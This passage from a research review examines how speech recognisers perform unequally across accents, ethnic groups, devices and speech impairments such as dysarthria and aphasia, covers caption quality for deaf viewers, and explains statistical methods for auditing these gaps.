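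| Echo | Reverberation time of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second | Ethnic groups: slightly wider for four models at 1 second (1.09–1.13) |
| Inserted silence | 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording's length | Accents: wider for Whisper's small version at 25% (4.64) and its large version at 75% (1.38) |
| Dropouts | 10%, 20% and 30% of the sound erased | Narrower for every model at 30% (ethnic groups 0.36–0.79, accents 0.32–0.99) |

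The narrower gaps under heavy damage came with much higher error rates. With 30% of the sound erased, the average WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate of the nine models on Fair-Speech, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. On clean recordings, its WER was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of 3. If dropouts simply added 29 points to both rates, they would be 37.5% and 31.8%. The ratio would fall to 1.2, but the gap would still be 5.7 points.

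More worryingly, noise widened the accent gap for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The model had the smallest accent ratio of the nine on clean recordings, but its ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96 at an SNR of 10 decibels. Its WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. The fall is probably due to chance, since noise is unlikely to improve recognition and the Canadian group had only 99 recordings. Without that group, the accent ratio grew by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.63. The comparison between Indian and US accents is more reliable because those groups are the largest, and the gap between them roughly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

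The figure of 4.64 for inserted silence is much less reliable. It arose because the WER for African accents on Whisper's small version rose from about 20% to about 85%. That group had 51 recordings with roughly 520 words, so the increase amounts to about 340 extra errors. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and one or two such transcripts could account for nearly all of those errors. The effect also almost disappeared with longer silences. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a short silence triggers these loops in particular accents, but loops occurring by chance in a few recordings would produce the same result.

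The results for Whisper's large version were just as erratic. With 75% silence, its WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England, mostly because of inserted words. Silence can evidently cause hallucinations, which matters for learners who pause to think, but these results don't show that any one group is consistently affected most.

The choice of recogniser strongly affects how many words are wrongly inserted when sound is missing. With 30% of the sound erased from Fair-Speech recordings, Whisper's small version inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353, of which 3% were repetitions.

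Echo reduced the newer recognisers' accuracy only slightly. At a reverberation time of 1 second, the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 4.7% to 5.0%, and that of Whisper's large version from 7.8% to 8.4%. Pronunciation scorers may be affected more, because they can't use context to fill in a consonant that the echo has obscured.

The researchers applied each kind of damage separately, whereas a cheap phone in a noisy kitchen combines several. They also left out filtering, partly because others had already studied it, so the experiment doesn't show whether losing high frequencies over a narrow Bluetooth link affects some accents more than others. There is some evidence that compression affects speakers unequally. In their survey, Lin and colleagues cite research in which telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degraded women's voices more than men's.

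### A cheaper device may also run a weaker model

When an app transcribes speech on the device, the hardware limits the size of the recogniser. The largest version of Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters and needs about 3.1 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The smallest has 39 million and needs less than 0.1 gigabytes. Apps that send the audio to a server avoid this limit but need a network connection.

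Switching to a smaller model can increase errors more for some groups than for others. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests on clean Fair-Speech audio, moving from Whisper's large version to its small one raised the WER from 9.4% to 10.5% for white speakers and from 10.2% to 18.6% for Black speakers. If a developer chose the small model to suit cheaper phones, Black users would experience most of the extra errors.

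Developers can also compress a large model by storing each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation), setting many parameters to zero (pruning), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on Whisper models.

Pruning half the parameters of the largest version raised the WER on Fair-Speech by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers, and hardly changed it for white speakers. To express the gap as time, the researchers estimated how long it takes to correct a minute of speech:

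$$T_g = \text{WER}_g \cdot C \cdot r$$

Here $C$ is the number of seconds needed to fix one error and $r$ is the number of words per minute. At 5 seconds per error, Black speakers needed 30 seconds more correction per minute of speech than Asian speakers before pruning, and 64 seconds more after it. These times depend on the assumed 5 seconds, but the 111% increase in the gap doesn't, because $C$ cancels out.

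The max/min ratio can make a gap look smaller when it has grown. Pruning Whisper's second-smallest version reduced the ratio on Fair-Speech by 34% but increased the difference in correction time by 24%.

Quantisation reduced accuracy less in large models than in small ones. Storing parameters in 8 bits made almost no difference for most groups, although it raised the WER by about 2 to 3 points for four African accents with few recordings. One 4-bit method also made little difference in the largest version, but in the smallest it raised the WER on Common Voice by 5.5 points for Canadian accents and 13.2 points for African accents. On a collection of African-accented English, the share of transcripts with long repetitions or excessive length also rose, from 1.2% to 6.3% for Yoruba speakers and from 1.5% to 9.2% for Hausa speakers. Distillation narrowed the relative gaps between groups in 21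 of 27 comparisons, but it lowered average accuracy in all 27.

The pruning result is the most striking, but the quantisation result may be more relevant to phones. Pruning that scatters zeros through a model saves little time or memory unless the software and chip can skip them. Quantisation is more common on small devices, and its worst effects were in the smallest model, which is the most likely to run on a cheap phone.

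Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether noisier recordings could explain the gaps between ethnic groups. They estimated the SNR of every Fair-Speech recording, used regression to remove its effect on WER and compared the groups again. The differences remained statistically significant in all 34 combinations of model and precision, and the max/min ratio rose by 15% on average. Noise therefore doesn't explain the gaps, and may have hidden part of them. Their SNR estimate doesn't capture echo or distortion, so differences in either could still contribute to the gaps.

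This remaining doubt applies more to the original gap than to its growth after pruning. The full and pruned models processed the same recordings, so a difference in recording quality can't by itself explain the increase. It could still contribute if pruning made the model more sensitive to echo and one group's recordings had more echo.

### The shortage of device audits

Lin and colleagues report emerging evidence that the effect of hardware can vary with the speaker, but say that systematic audits across device types are largely absent. The parallel-recording studies have between two and eight speakers each, and most measured vowels instead of marks or transcripts. MUSCAT has few speakers per language. The experiments on damaged audio have many speakers, but the damage is artificial. *Libri-Adapt* combined accents with real microphones, but used a recogniser that is now obsolete.

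The combination of accent and device matters because the two are correlated across the population. Lin and colleagues write that recordings of marginalised groups come disproportionately from echoing rooms and poor equipment, and that a model may learn to treat the sound of the room and equipment as a proxy for the group. A better microphone might therefore reduce what looks like an accuracy gap between accents, but current studies are too small or too artificial to show by how much.

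## How well do assistive tools serve people with impaired speech and people who read captions?

When someone with cerebral palsy dictates an email, the errors are in how the software transcribes their own voice. They know what they said, so they can find and fix the wrong words, though every fix takes some of the effort that dictation should save. The errors in a deaf employee's meeting captions come from other people's voices and equipment, and if the employee can't hear the speaker at all, a fluent but wrong sentence looks the same as a correct one.

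### Dysarthria, from mild to severe

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Five of the speakers had cerebral palsy and three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They wore head-mounted microphones in a laboratory, so a laptop across a table would probably give worse results. The table shows the average word error rate (WER), with each recording's WER capped at 100%. GPT-4o and Gemini are audio language models, and the last column gives their results with a written prompt.

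| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% | |
| Whisper, large version | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% | |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
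| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% | 72.9% |

For mild dysarthria, most of the eight services were about as accurate as recognisers usually are on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, even the best service got about half the words wrong. Each category included very few people (two mild, two moderate and four severe), and people in the same category differed a lot. Averaged over all eight services, the word error rate was 49% for one speaker with severe dysarthria and 78% for another.

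Accuracy varied widely around these averages from sentence to sentence. Across all the services, 10% of the transcripts of severely dysarthric speech were perfect and 28% had at least as many errors as the sentence had words. Somebody with severe dysarthria therefore can't predict whether a service will transcribe their next sentence correctly. The researchers left out recordings of one or two words, so the results are weak evidence about short commands such as "lights off".

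The prompt told the models that the speech was dysarthric and asked for a word-for-word transcript in English. It helped OpenAI's two models with severely dysarthric speech, mainly by making them less likely to write in other languages. Without a prompt, GPT-4o wrote in another language on 38 of the 284 severe recordings and GPT-4o Mini on 54. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became "Lygau mae sawl bacyns", which looks like Welsh. With a prompt, each model made this mistake at most 11 times, so GPT-4o made it at least 27 fewer times. If the WER for each of those 27 or more transcripts fell from 100% to a typical 53%, that explains at least 4.5 points of GPT-4o's 7-point improvement.

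A shorter prompt that asked for English and didn't mention dysarthria worked nearly as well for GPT-4o, with a WER of 54.5%. Google's Gemini models rarely changed language, and prompting didn't consistently help them. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%, so developers would have to test a prompt on each model before relying on it.

Alsayegh and Masood also tested whether transcripts with wrong words still preserved the meaning. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words and gives 100 for a perfect match. The higher the WER, the lower the score tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.95). Only 23 of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of 50% or more had a BERTScore of at least 70.

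That count probably misses some usable transcripts. One speaker said "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" and Whisper returned "Okay. She wore warm fleece overalls." The WER is 50% and the BERTScore only 58, yet a reader would understand what the speaker meant. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", with a WER of 57%. This transcript is more dangerous because it sounds plausible, so a stranger would have no reason to doubt it.

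A much larger test gives a lower average error rate. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, whose speakers have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 13.4%. The large version of Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a rate of 14.4%, so newer open systems had improved on it by only one percentage point. The test did not include the largest commercial models.

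Severity probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the smaller study, Whisper's average WER across all 732 recordings was about 27%, because 39% of the recordings came from people with severe dysarthria. Moure and colleagues also found that errors rose sharply with severity, most steeply for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. An average WER for "dysarthric speech" therefore depends heavily on who volunteered to record.

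The researchers also gave ten audio language models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's description of the voice, such as "imprecise consonants". This barely changed some models' transcripts and made other models' transcripts worse. In two models, another speaker's profile did about as much harm as the correct one, and unrelated text of the same length did almost as much. The models evidently could not use a description of slurred speech to recognize it better. They may have had too few examples to learn from, since further training on recordings of such speech reduced errors.

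### Dementia and aphasia

Dementia can affect the voice as well as memory. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used the small and medium versions of Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on". The word error rate (WER) averaged about 32% for the 25 people with dementia, 14% for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 12% for the 30 with neither. These rates are for Whisper and don't measure how well Alexa understood the speakers.

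People with dementia were 78 years old on average, compared with 71 for the unimpaired group. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, the researchers still found a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two groups. Their regression implies that the gap shrinks from roughly 22 points with the small version of Whisper to 6 with the medium one. Small models on cheap devices could therefore widen this gap too.

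The gap was widest for commands that control devices and almost absent for reminders. Length may explain part of this difference, because many device commands are very short, such as "Alexa, pause" or "Alexa, play jazz". One wrong word in a two-word command gives a WER of 50%, and the recogniser has little context to work from.

Cohn and colleagues found more errors in speech that was quieter or had more shimmer, which is variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. People with dementia spoke more quietly and had more shimmer. Errors also rose when pauses took up less of the recording, and the speakers with dementia, surprisingly, paused less. The researchers suggest that these speakers may have left a shorter gap after "Alexa", but they did not test this. Participants spoke to the device over Zoom, so differences in their computers and distance from the microphone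 could have affected the measured loudness.

Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage, often from a stroke. Someone with aphasia may articulate clearly but struggle to find words, or produce the wrong ones. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on speech from 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. The word error rate (WER) was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia on every service. The most accurate service, Rev AI, had a WER of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the others. The researchers collected the transcripts in October 2023, and the companies have changed their systems since then, so the size of the gap may have changed too.

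The kind of aphasia affected accuracy more than the choice of service did. Averaged over the six services, the word error rate was 12% for anomic aphasia, in which speech is fluent but the speaker has trouble finding words, and 31% for global aphasia, the most severe kind. Whisper ranked third for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, so a single ranking for all people with aphasia could lead some of them to the wrong product.

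A transcript can also match the sound closely without being useful to the speaker. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia whether software should write down everything in speech such as "H- he he wanted to, they were, um, ball, they were having a ball". All six preferred a version without the hesitations, fragments and repetitions, though some thought a fuller record could be useful for tracking progress in speech therapy. The researchers used the shortest version as the reference for their main results, in which Amazon's service did better than Whisper. The order reversed when they left the hesitations and repetitions in.

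### How software cuts off people who pause

All these error rates come from complete recordings, but a voice assistant can stop listening before the speaker has finished. In a simple design, a detector labels each short slice of sound as speech or silence, and the device stops listening once the silence exceeds a fixed limit.

A few long pauses are enough to make this unreliable. If a command contains $n$ pauses and each has a probability $q$ of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the chance that the software hears the whole command is

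$$P(\text{complete}) = (1-q)^n$$

A fluent speaker who pauses once, with a 5% risk of being cut off, finishes 95% of the time. Someone who pauses three times, with a 30% risk each time, finishes 34% of the time, even if the software would have recognised every word correctly. A longer silence limit would help, but it would make the device slower to respond to everyone, because it has to wait that long after the last word.

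Stuttering can cause pauses that a speech detector may treat as silence. In a block, the speaker is trying to produce a sound and nothing comes out. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) surveyed people who stutter about the voice assistants then available. Of 59 respondents, 36 reported that assistants cut them off, and 34 that assistants did not understand them well enough. One respondent said the cut-offs made them feel rushed, which made their stutter worse. A device's time limit can therefore cause more of these pauses.

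Quiet speech can be lost at the same stage if the detector classifies it as silence. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper sometimes returned nothing when a person with dementia spoke softly. Having to say a wake word, such as "Alexa", is another obstacle. Two people with dementia had so much trouble saying it correctly that Cohn and colleagues had too few commands from them to analyse.

Accuracy tests tend to leave out these failures. Microsoft's default service stopped transcribing at the long pauses typical of aphasia, so Mei and colleagues used its continuous mode for their comparison. That was sensible for measuring recognition, but an app that keeps the default would lose speech that is counted as successfully transcribed in the published word error rate.

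### Words nobody said

Long pauses can also lead a recogniser to add text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. They ran each recording twice, looked for extra text that differed between runs, and checked those cases by hand. This method misses invented text that was identical in both runs, so it probably undercounts.

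Whisper produced confirmed hallucinations for 187 recordings, 1.7% of those from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Some were harmless repetitions, but in 38% of the affected transcripts the invented text included violence, false personal details or false authority, such as a made-up website. After one speaker's hesitant sentence about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". A reader could easily mistake a sentence like this for something the speaker said, whereas a single wrong word often looks wrong.

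Pauses are a plausible cause because the decoder receives little sound during silence and can rely on text prediction instead. Silence or very faint sound made up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 15% of the other recordings. The researchers' regression implies that this difference raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, which is too little to explain the whole gap between the groups. Aphasia was still associated with more hallucinations after the researchers adjusted for pauses, though this result was only marginally significant.

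When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still hallucinated on only 12, nine of them from people with aphasia. Services from five other companies produced no hallucinations on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so another system could have failed on different ones. The later audit by Mei and colleagues, which used transcripts from October 2023, supports the conclusion better. It confirmed 56 hallucinations from Whisper, 53 of them in speech from people with aphasia, and found none from the other five services.

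Hallucination now affects more than one company's product. For *HALAS* (2026), people labelled the hallucinations of seven current recognisers on recordings of earnings calls, and all seven produced some. Whisper's large version is still unreliable when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the model returned text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

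Audio language models also hallucinate. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B rarely hallucinated on parliamentary speeches, but the rate rose to as much as 20% on noisier phone calls. That figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% for aphasia, because the researchers labelled hallucinations using WER and a score for differences in meaning. The recent tests show that current systems still hallucinate, but they used ordinary speech or no speech at all, so it is unclear whether people with aphasia are still disproportionately affected. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports the only direct retest, which ran a modified Whisper of the same name on the aphasia recordings that had caused problems. The model produced no harmful hallucinations but got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings.

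### Impaired speech in a speaking test

Automated scoring doesn't always give lower marks when speech recognition makes more errors. Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments*, compared marks from human raters with marks from SpeechRater, the testing company ETS's scoring software, on six TOEFL speaking questions. One group of test takers had documented speech or hearing impairments and received special arrangements. Another group had no such arrangements, but human raters had noticed signs of a speech impairment and passed the answers to a senior colleague. SpeechRater tended to give both groups higher marks than human raters did.

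In a smaller subsample, the word error rate was also higher for these groups than for other candidates, so the researchers thought the recogniser contributed to the discrepancy. The software may have given credit for features that the impairment left intact, or the human raters may have marked the impairment itself too harshly. These explanations have opposite implications for fairness, and comparing the two sets of marks can't distinguish between them. The researchers called the study small and exploratory, and it is now nine years old, so it is weak evidence of how current software would score the same candidates.

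### What caption readers can follow

The most informative recent study of captions is *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), from Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. The researchers showed 216 caption users clips from live American television, such as news, sport and game shows. Each clip had either its broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, or captions from a commercial speech recogniser. Viewers saw each kind of caption both in time with the sound and with a typical delay, and rated quality from 1 to 7.

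| Captions | WER | Rating without delay | Rating with typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 33.8% | 5.09 | 3.66 (7 to 12 seconds) |
| Recogniser | 17.2% | 5.20 | 4.81 (2 seconds) |

The recogniser's captions had half the word error rate (WER) of the broadcast captions, but when both were synchronised with the sound, viewers rated the recogniser's captions only about 0.1 points higher, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Delaying the recogniser's captions by two seconds lowered their rating by 0.4 points. WER doesn't measure delay, so a perfect transcript still scores 0% even if it appears after the speaker has moved on to another slide.

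WER also doesn't measure whether captions give readers the information that listeners get from the voice. Suppose one person in a meeting asks "Can you finish by Friday?" and another answers "No. Monday." If the captions read "can you finish by friday no monday", every word is right and the WER is zero, but the reader can't tell who said what, or even that two people spoke. In the Gallaudet study, missing speaker labels and wrong punctuation were among the recogniser's most common faults, while the broadcast captions more often left out whole stretches of speech. On the other hand, writing "tick tock" for "TikTok" counts as two errors, even though most viewers would work out what was meant.

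Regulators in Britain and Canada use a measure called NER that is meant to address this. Trained evaluators compare the captions with the video, count errors in punctuation and speaker labels as well as words, and weight each error by its severity. A score of 98 out of 100 counts as good. The broadcast captions did slightly better on this measure, averaging 95.3 against 94.3 for the recogniser, but only 11 of the 70 broadcast transcripts and 4 of the 70 from the recogniser reached 98.

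Both NER and WER correlated moderately to highly with viewers' ratings of the broadcast captions, but much more weakly with their ratings of the recogniser's captions. Part of the drop for WER is expected, because the recogniser's error rates varied less from clip to clip, and a narrower range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, a regulator comparing the two kinds of captions by WER would conclude that one is twice as good, even though the people who use them see almost no difference.

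Viewers' ratings are also imperfect, because someone who can't hear the programme may not notice a missing sentence. Hearing and hard-of-hearing participants preferred the recogniser's captions more strongly than deaf participants did, perhaps because they could hear what the broadcast captions left out. They also objected more to delay than deaf participants did. Participants reported how much they had understood but weren't tested on it. A quiz about each clip would better measure what the captions failed to convey.

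Television is also easier to caption than a meeting, because presenters generally use good microphones. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that noise, specialised vocabulary and a speaker's accent can all greatly reduce caption accuracy. Few studies measure the accuracy of live captions by speaker accent, so the best available guide is how accurately recognisers transcribe recorded speech. If meeting captions performed as they did in McGuire's reading test, a deaf employee could follow an American colleague almost perfectly but would miss about one word in eight from a Vietnamese colleague.

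Caption errors could also hurt the Vietnamese colleague. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the content and the speaker. Someone who reads only the captions may blame the speaker for the software's mistakes, and the speaker may never see the faulty text.

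## How can an audit separate the effect of the voice from that of the recording?

Suppose an auditor finds that a dictation app makes twice as many errors for speakers of one accent as for speakers of another. If the worse-served speakers also tend to own cheaper phones, the cause may be the accent, the phones or both. Training the recogniser on more recordings of the accent would help with the first cause, and a better microphone would help with the second. Statisticians call this problem confounding. The two possible causes vary together, so comparing group averages can't separate them.

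Confounding can also mislead a model during training. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, split two standard collections of dysarthric and unimpaired speech recordings into parts with and without speech. Most of the dysarthria classifiers they tested separated the two groups of speakers as well or considerably better using the parts without speech. These classifiers had probably learned differences in background noise or equipment.

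An auditor can run the same check on any collection by training a classifier to predict a speaker's group from the pauses alone. If it beats chance on speakers who were not in its training data, the groups' recordings differ in something besides speech. If it doesn't beat chance, the result is less informative, since noise suppression may have removed the background sound from the pauses.

Recording equipment also affects how well software can identify an accent. Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, trained classifiers to assign German speakers to nine regions. With the same microphone in training and testing, the classifier correctly placed 36% of speakers, averaged over the regions. With different microphones, it placed 27%. Guessing would place 11%, so changing the microphone removed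 more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

### Two accents on two devices

The word error rates (WERs) in this table are invented, but they show what an audit has to measure.

| | Headset | Cheap phone |
|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 5% | 8% |
| Accent B | 9% | 18% |

On the headset, speakers of accent B have a WER 4 points higher than speakers of accent A. For speakers of A, switching to the phone adds 3 points. If these effects simply added up, speakers of B would have a WER of 12% on the phone. They have 18%, and the extra 6 points are the interaction, the part that arises only when the accent and the phone occur together:

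$$(18-9)-(8-5)=6$$

Now suppose that 80% of A's speakers own the headset but only 20% of B's do, and everyone else uses the phone. The average WER is 5.6% for A and 16.2% for B, a raw gap of 10.6 points. If B's speakers had A's mix of devices, their average would be 10.8% and the gap would be 5.2 points, so the devices seem to account for 5.4 points. But if A's speakers had B's mix, their average would be 7.4% and the gap would be 8.8 points, so the devices seem to account for only 1.8. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the phone raises WER more for B's speakers than for A's, so no single percentage of the gap is "due to accent". An audit can avoid this problem by publishing the WER for all four combinations of accent and device.

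Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether the audit compares error rates by ratio or by difference. If speakers of B had a WER of 14.4% on the phone, their rate would be 1.8 times A's on both devices, but the gap would still grow from 4 to 6.4 percentage points.

In the worst case, every speaker of A in the sample uses a headset and every speaker of B uses a phone. The auditor then sees only the 5% and the 18%, and no statistical method can estimate the other two cells without assumptions from outside the data.

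### What different audit designs can show

If everyone reads the same text, as in the Speech Accent Archive, differences in vocabulary and grammar disappear, and any remaining gap in accuracy comes from the sound. But the sound still includes the room and the microphone, so identical text alone doesn't separate the voice from the recording. Herron and colleagues also point out that if groups use different words, a test with identical texts can't faithfully estimate the bias they experience.

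Fair-Speech, the collection Ginjala and colleagues used, contains voice commands that speakers phrased in their own words. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record them. The researchers used broad prompts, such as how participants would search for a song, to avoid the unnatural pauses and mispronounced names that come with reading aloud. Participants recorded themselves on mobile devices, and the labels cover age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language but not the phone. A raw gap between groups in Fair-Speech can therefore reflect differences in wording, voice or recording.

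An audit can also make the recordings as alike as possible. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) uses a collection from the audio company Sonos because its recordings are clean and similar in quality for all speakers. This makes a gap easier to attribute to the speakers, but it fills only the headset column of the table, and someone with a cheap phone needs the other column.

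Recording each utterance on several devices at once gives the auditor results for the same speech on every device. The auditor subtracts each speaker's word error rate (WER) on one device from their WER on another, which cancels out the effects of the words and of anything about the voice that affects both devices equally. Comparing the average difference between groups then gives the interaction, which is how much more the change of device affects one group than another. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues recorded their multilingual conversations this way, but with too few speakers per language to compare groups. The design also leaves out how people use their own devices, because researchers usually put the microphones in fixed places in one room. A person with a cheap phone may also live in a noisier home.

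Damaging clean recordings artificially is cheaper and works with hundreds of speakers. Lin and colleagues define two checks for this design. If $R(g)$ is a group's average error on the original recordings and $R'(g)$ its error on the damaged ones, the checks are

$$|R'(A)-R'(B)|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\Delta(A)-\Delta(B)|\le\varepsilon',\quad \Delta(g)=R'(g)-R(g)$$

The left-hand check limits the gap after the damage, and the right-hand check limits the interaction. An audit needs both, because a tool with a constant gap of 10 points has no interaction, so it would pass the right-hand check.

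Artificially degrading recordings gives a fair comparison only if they were equally good to begin with. Suppose the researchers add noise 10 decibels below the speech. A recording that started with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 decibels ends up at about 10, while one that started at 15 ends up at 8.8, because the added noise combines with the noise already there. The group with worse microphones therefore gets a harder test.

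### Adjusting for the recording with regression

When the recordings already exist, an auditor can try to separate the effects statistically. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, model the number of errors in recording $j$ of speaker $i$ as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts, with mean $\lambda_{ij}$:

$$\log\lambda_{ij}=\log N_{ij}+\mu_{g(i)}+\theta^{\top}x_{ij}+r_i$$

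Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of words spoken, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the effect of the speaker's group, $x_{ij}$ holds other measured factors, which can include recording quality, and $r_i$ is the speaker's individual tendency to cause errors. To test for an interaction, an auditor adds the product of group and recording quality. Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects multiply. In the table of invented data, accent B multiplies the WER by 1.8, the phone multiplies it by 1.6, and the combination multiplies it by a further 1.25, so the WER rises from 5% to 18%.

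Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which two groups were equally easy to recognise. They added a nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11% and put it in 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. A plain comparison of WERs wrongly found a significant difference in 83.3% of 1,000 trials. With the nuisance factor in the regression, the rate fell to 5.1%, about what chance alone should produce.

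Adjustment is easier in the simulation than in a real audit, because the researchers knew exactly which recordings contained the nuisance. A rough measure of recording quality removes only part of the confounding. Adjustment can also remove too much. People who speak quietly, as the speakers with dementia in the previous section may have done, have a lower SNR on any microphone, so adjusting for SNR would attribute part of the effect of the voice to the recording.

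The same approach works for pronunciation marks. Duolingo's researchers compared people who had the same mark from human raters, but tested first language and operating system in separate regressions. If speakers of Indo-Aryan languages used Windows more often than others did, part of the apparent language bias could come from the device. Putting both factors and their product in one regression would test this.

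### Why the signal-to-noise ratio is not enough

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the most common measure of recording quality in these studies. Software can estimate it by comparing the sound energy during speech with the energy in the pauses, but this misses faults that occur only during speech. If a voice is too loud for the microphone, the peaks of the sound wave are cut off, which distorts the vowels. The pauses are as quiet as before, so the estimated SNR is still high.

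Echo mostly overlaps with the speech that follows it, so software that measures the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts much of it as speech. A narrow Bluetooth link removes high frequencies from both voice and noise, so it may hardly change the SNR. Noise suppression raises the SNR, as it did in the Zoom recordings. Two learners whose recordings both have an SNR of 25 decibels may therefore have very different chances of getting a fair mark for an "s".

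To address recording quality, Herron and colleagues dropped all Fair-Speech recordings below 10 decibels. This removes the noisiest recordings, but a group averaging 15 decibels and a group averaging 30 would both largely remain. A fuller audit would measure echo, bandwidth and clipped peaks separately, and log the device, the app and the type of connection.

### How many speakers does an audit need?

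An audit with 1,000 sentences sounds large, but if they come from ten people it mostly measures ten voices. A speaker who is hard to recognise in one sentence tends to be hard to recognise in the next. With $k$ speakers, $m$ sentences each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in errors due to differences between speakers, the sentences are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten speakers, 100 sentences each and $\rho=0.2$, that is 48. Even unlimited sentences from the same ten people would be worth no more than 50.

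An audit that treats recordings from the same speaker as independent can find a difference between groups where none exists. Liu and colleagues simulated two equally well-recognised groups, each with 100 speakers and 50 recordings per speaker. When speakers varied a lot, this method found a significant difference in 42.6% of trials, compared with 5.2% for a regression with a term for each speaker.

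The same thing happened with real recordings. Men's WER was 14% lower than women's on one 40-speaker test set from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 34% higher on another with 33 speakers. Both differences were significant under the simple method, which would mean that the recogniser was biased against women on one set and against men on the other. Neither difference was significant with the speaker term included.

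Auditors who don't want to rely on a regression can use the bootstrap to resample speakers. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes the general method, which resamples blocks of recordings instead of single ones. If each speaker forms a block, the auditor randomly draws as many speakers from each group as it originally had, allowing repeats, and includes all of a speaker's recordings each time that speaker is drawn. The auditor then calculates the gap, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

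This requires knowing who made each recording, and the public version of Fair-Speech has no speaker labels. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct them by treating each unique combination of personal attributes as one person, but got 146 "speakers" instead of 593. A possible workaround is to estimate from the data which recordings depend on each other and resample them in blocks, as in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022).

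In *Responsible Benchmarking*, Herron and colleagues also work out how many speakers a comparison needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers and $\delta$ is the gap to detect, each group needs

$$n>\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

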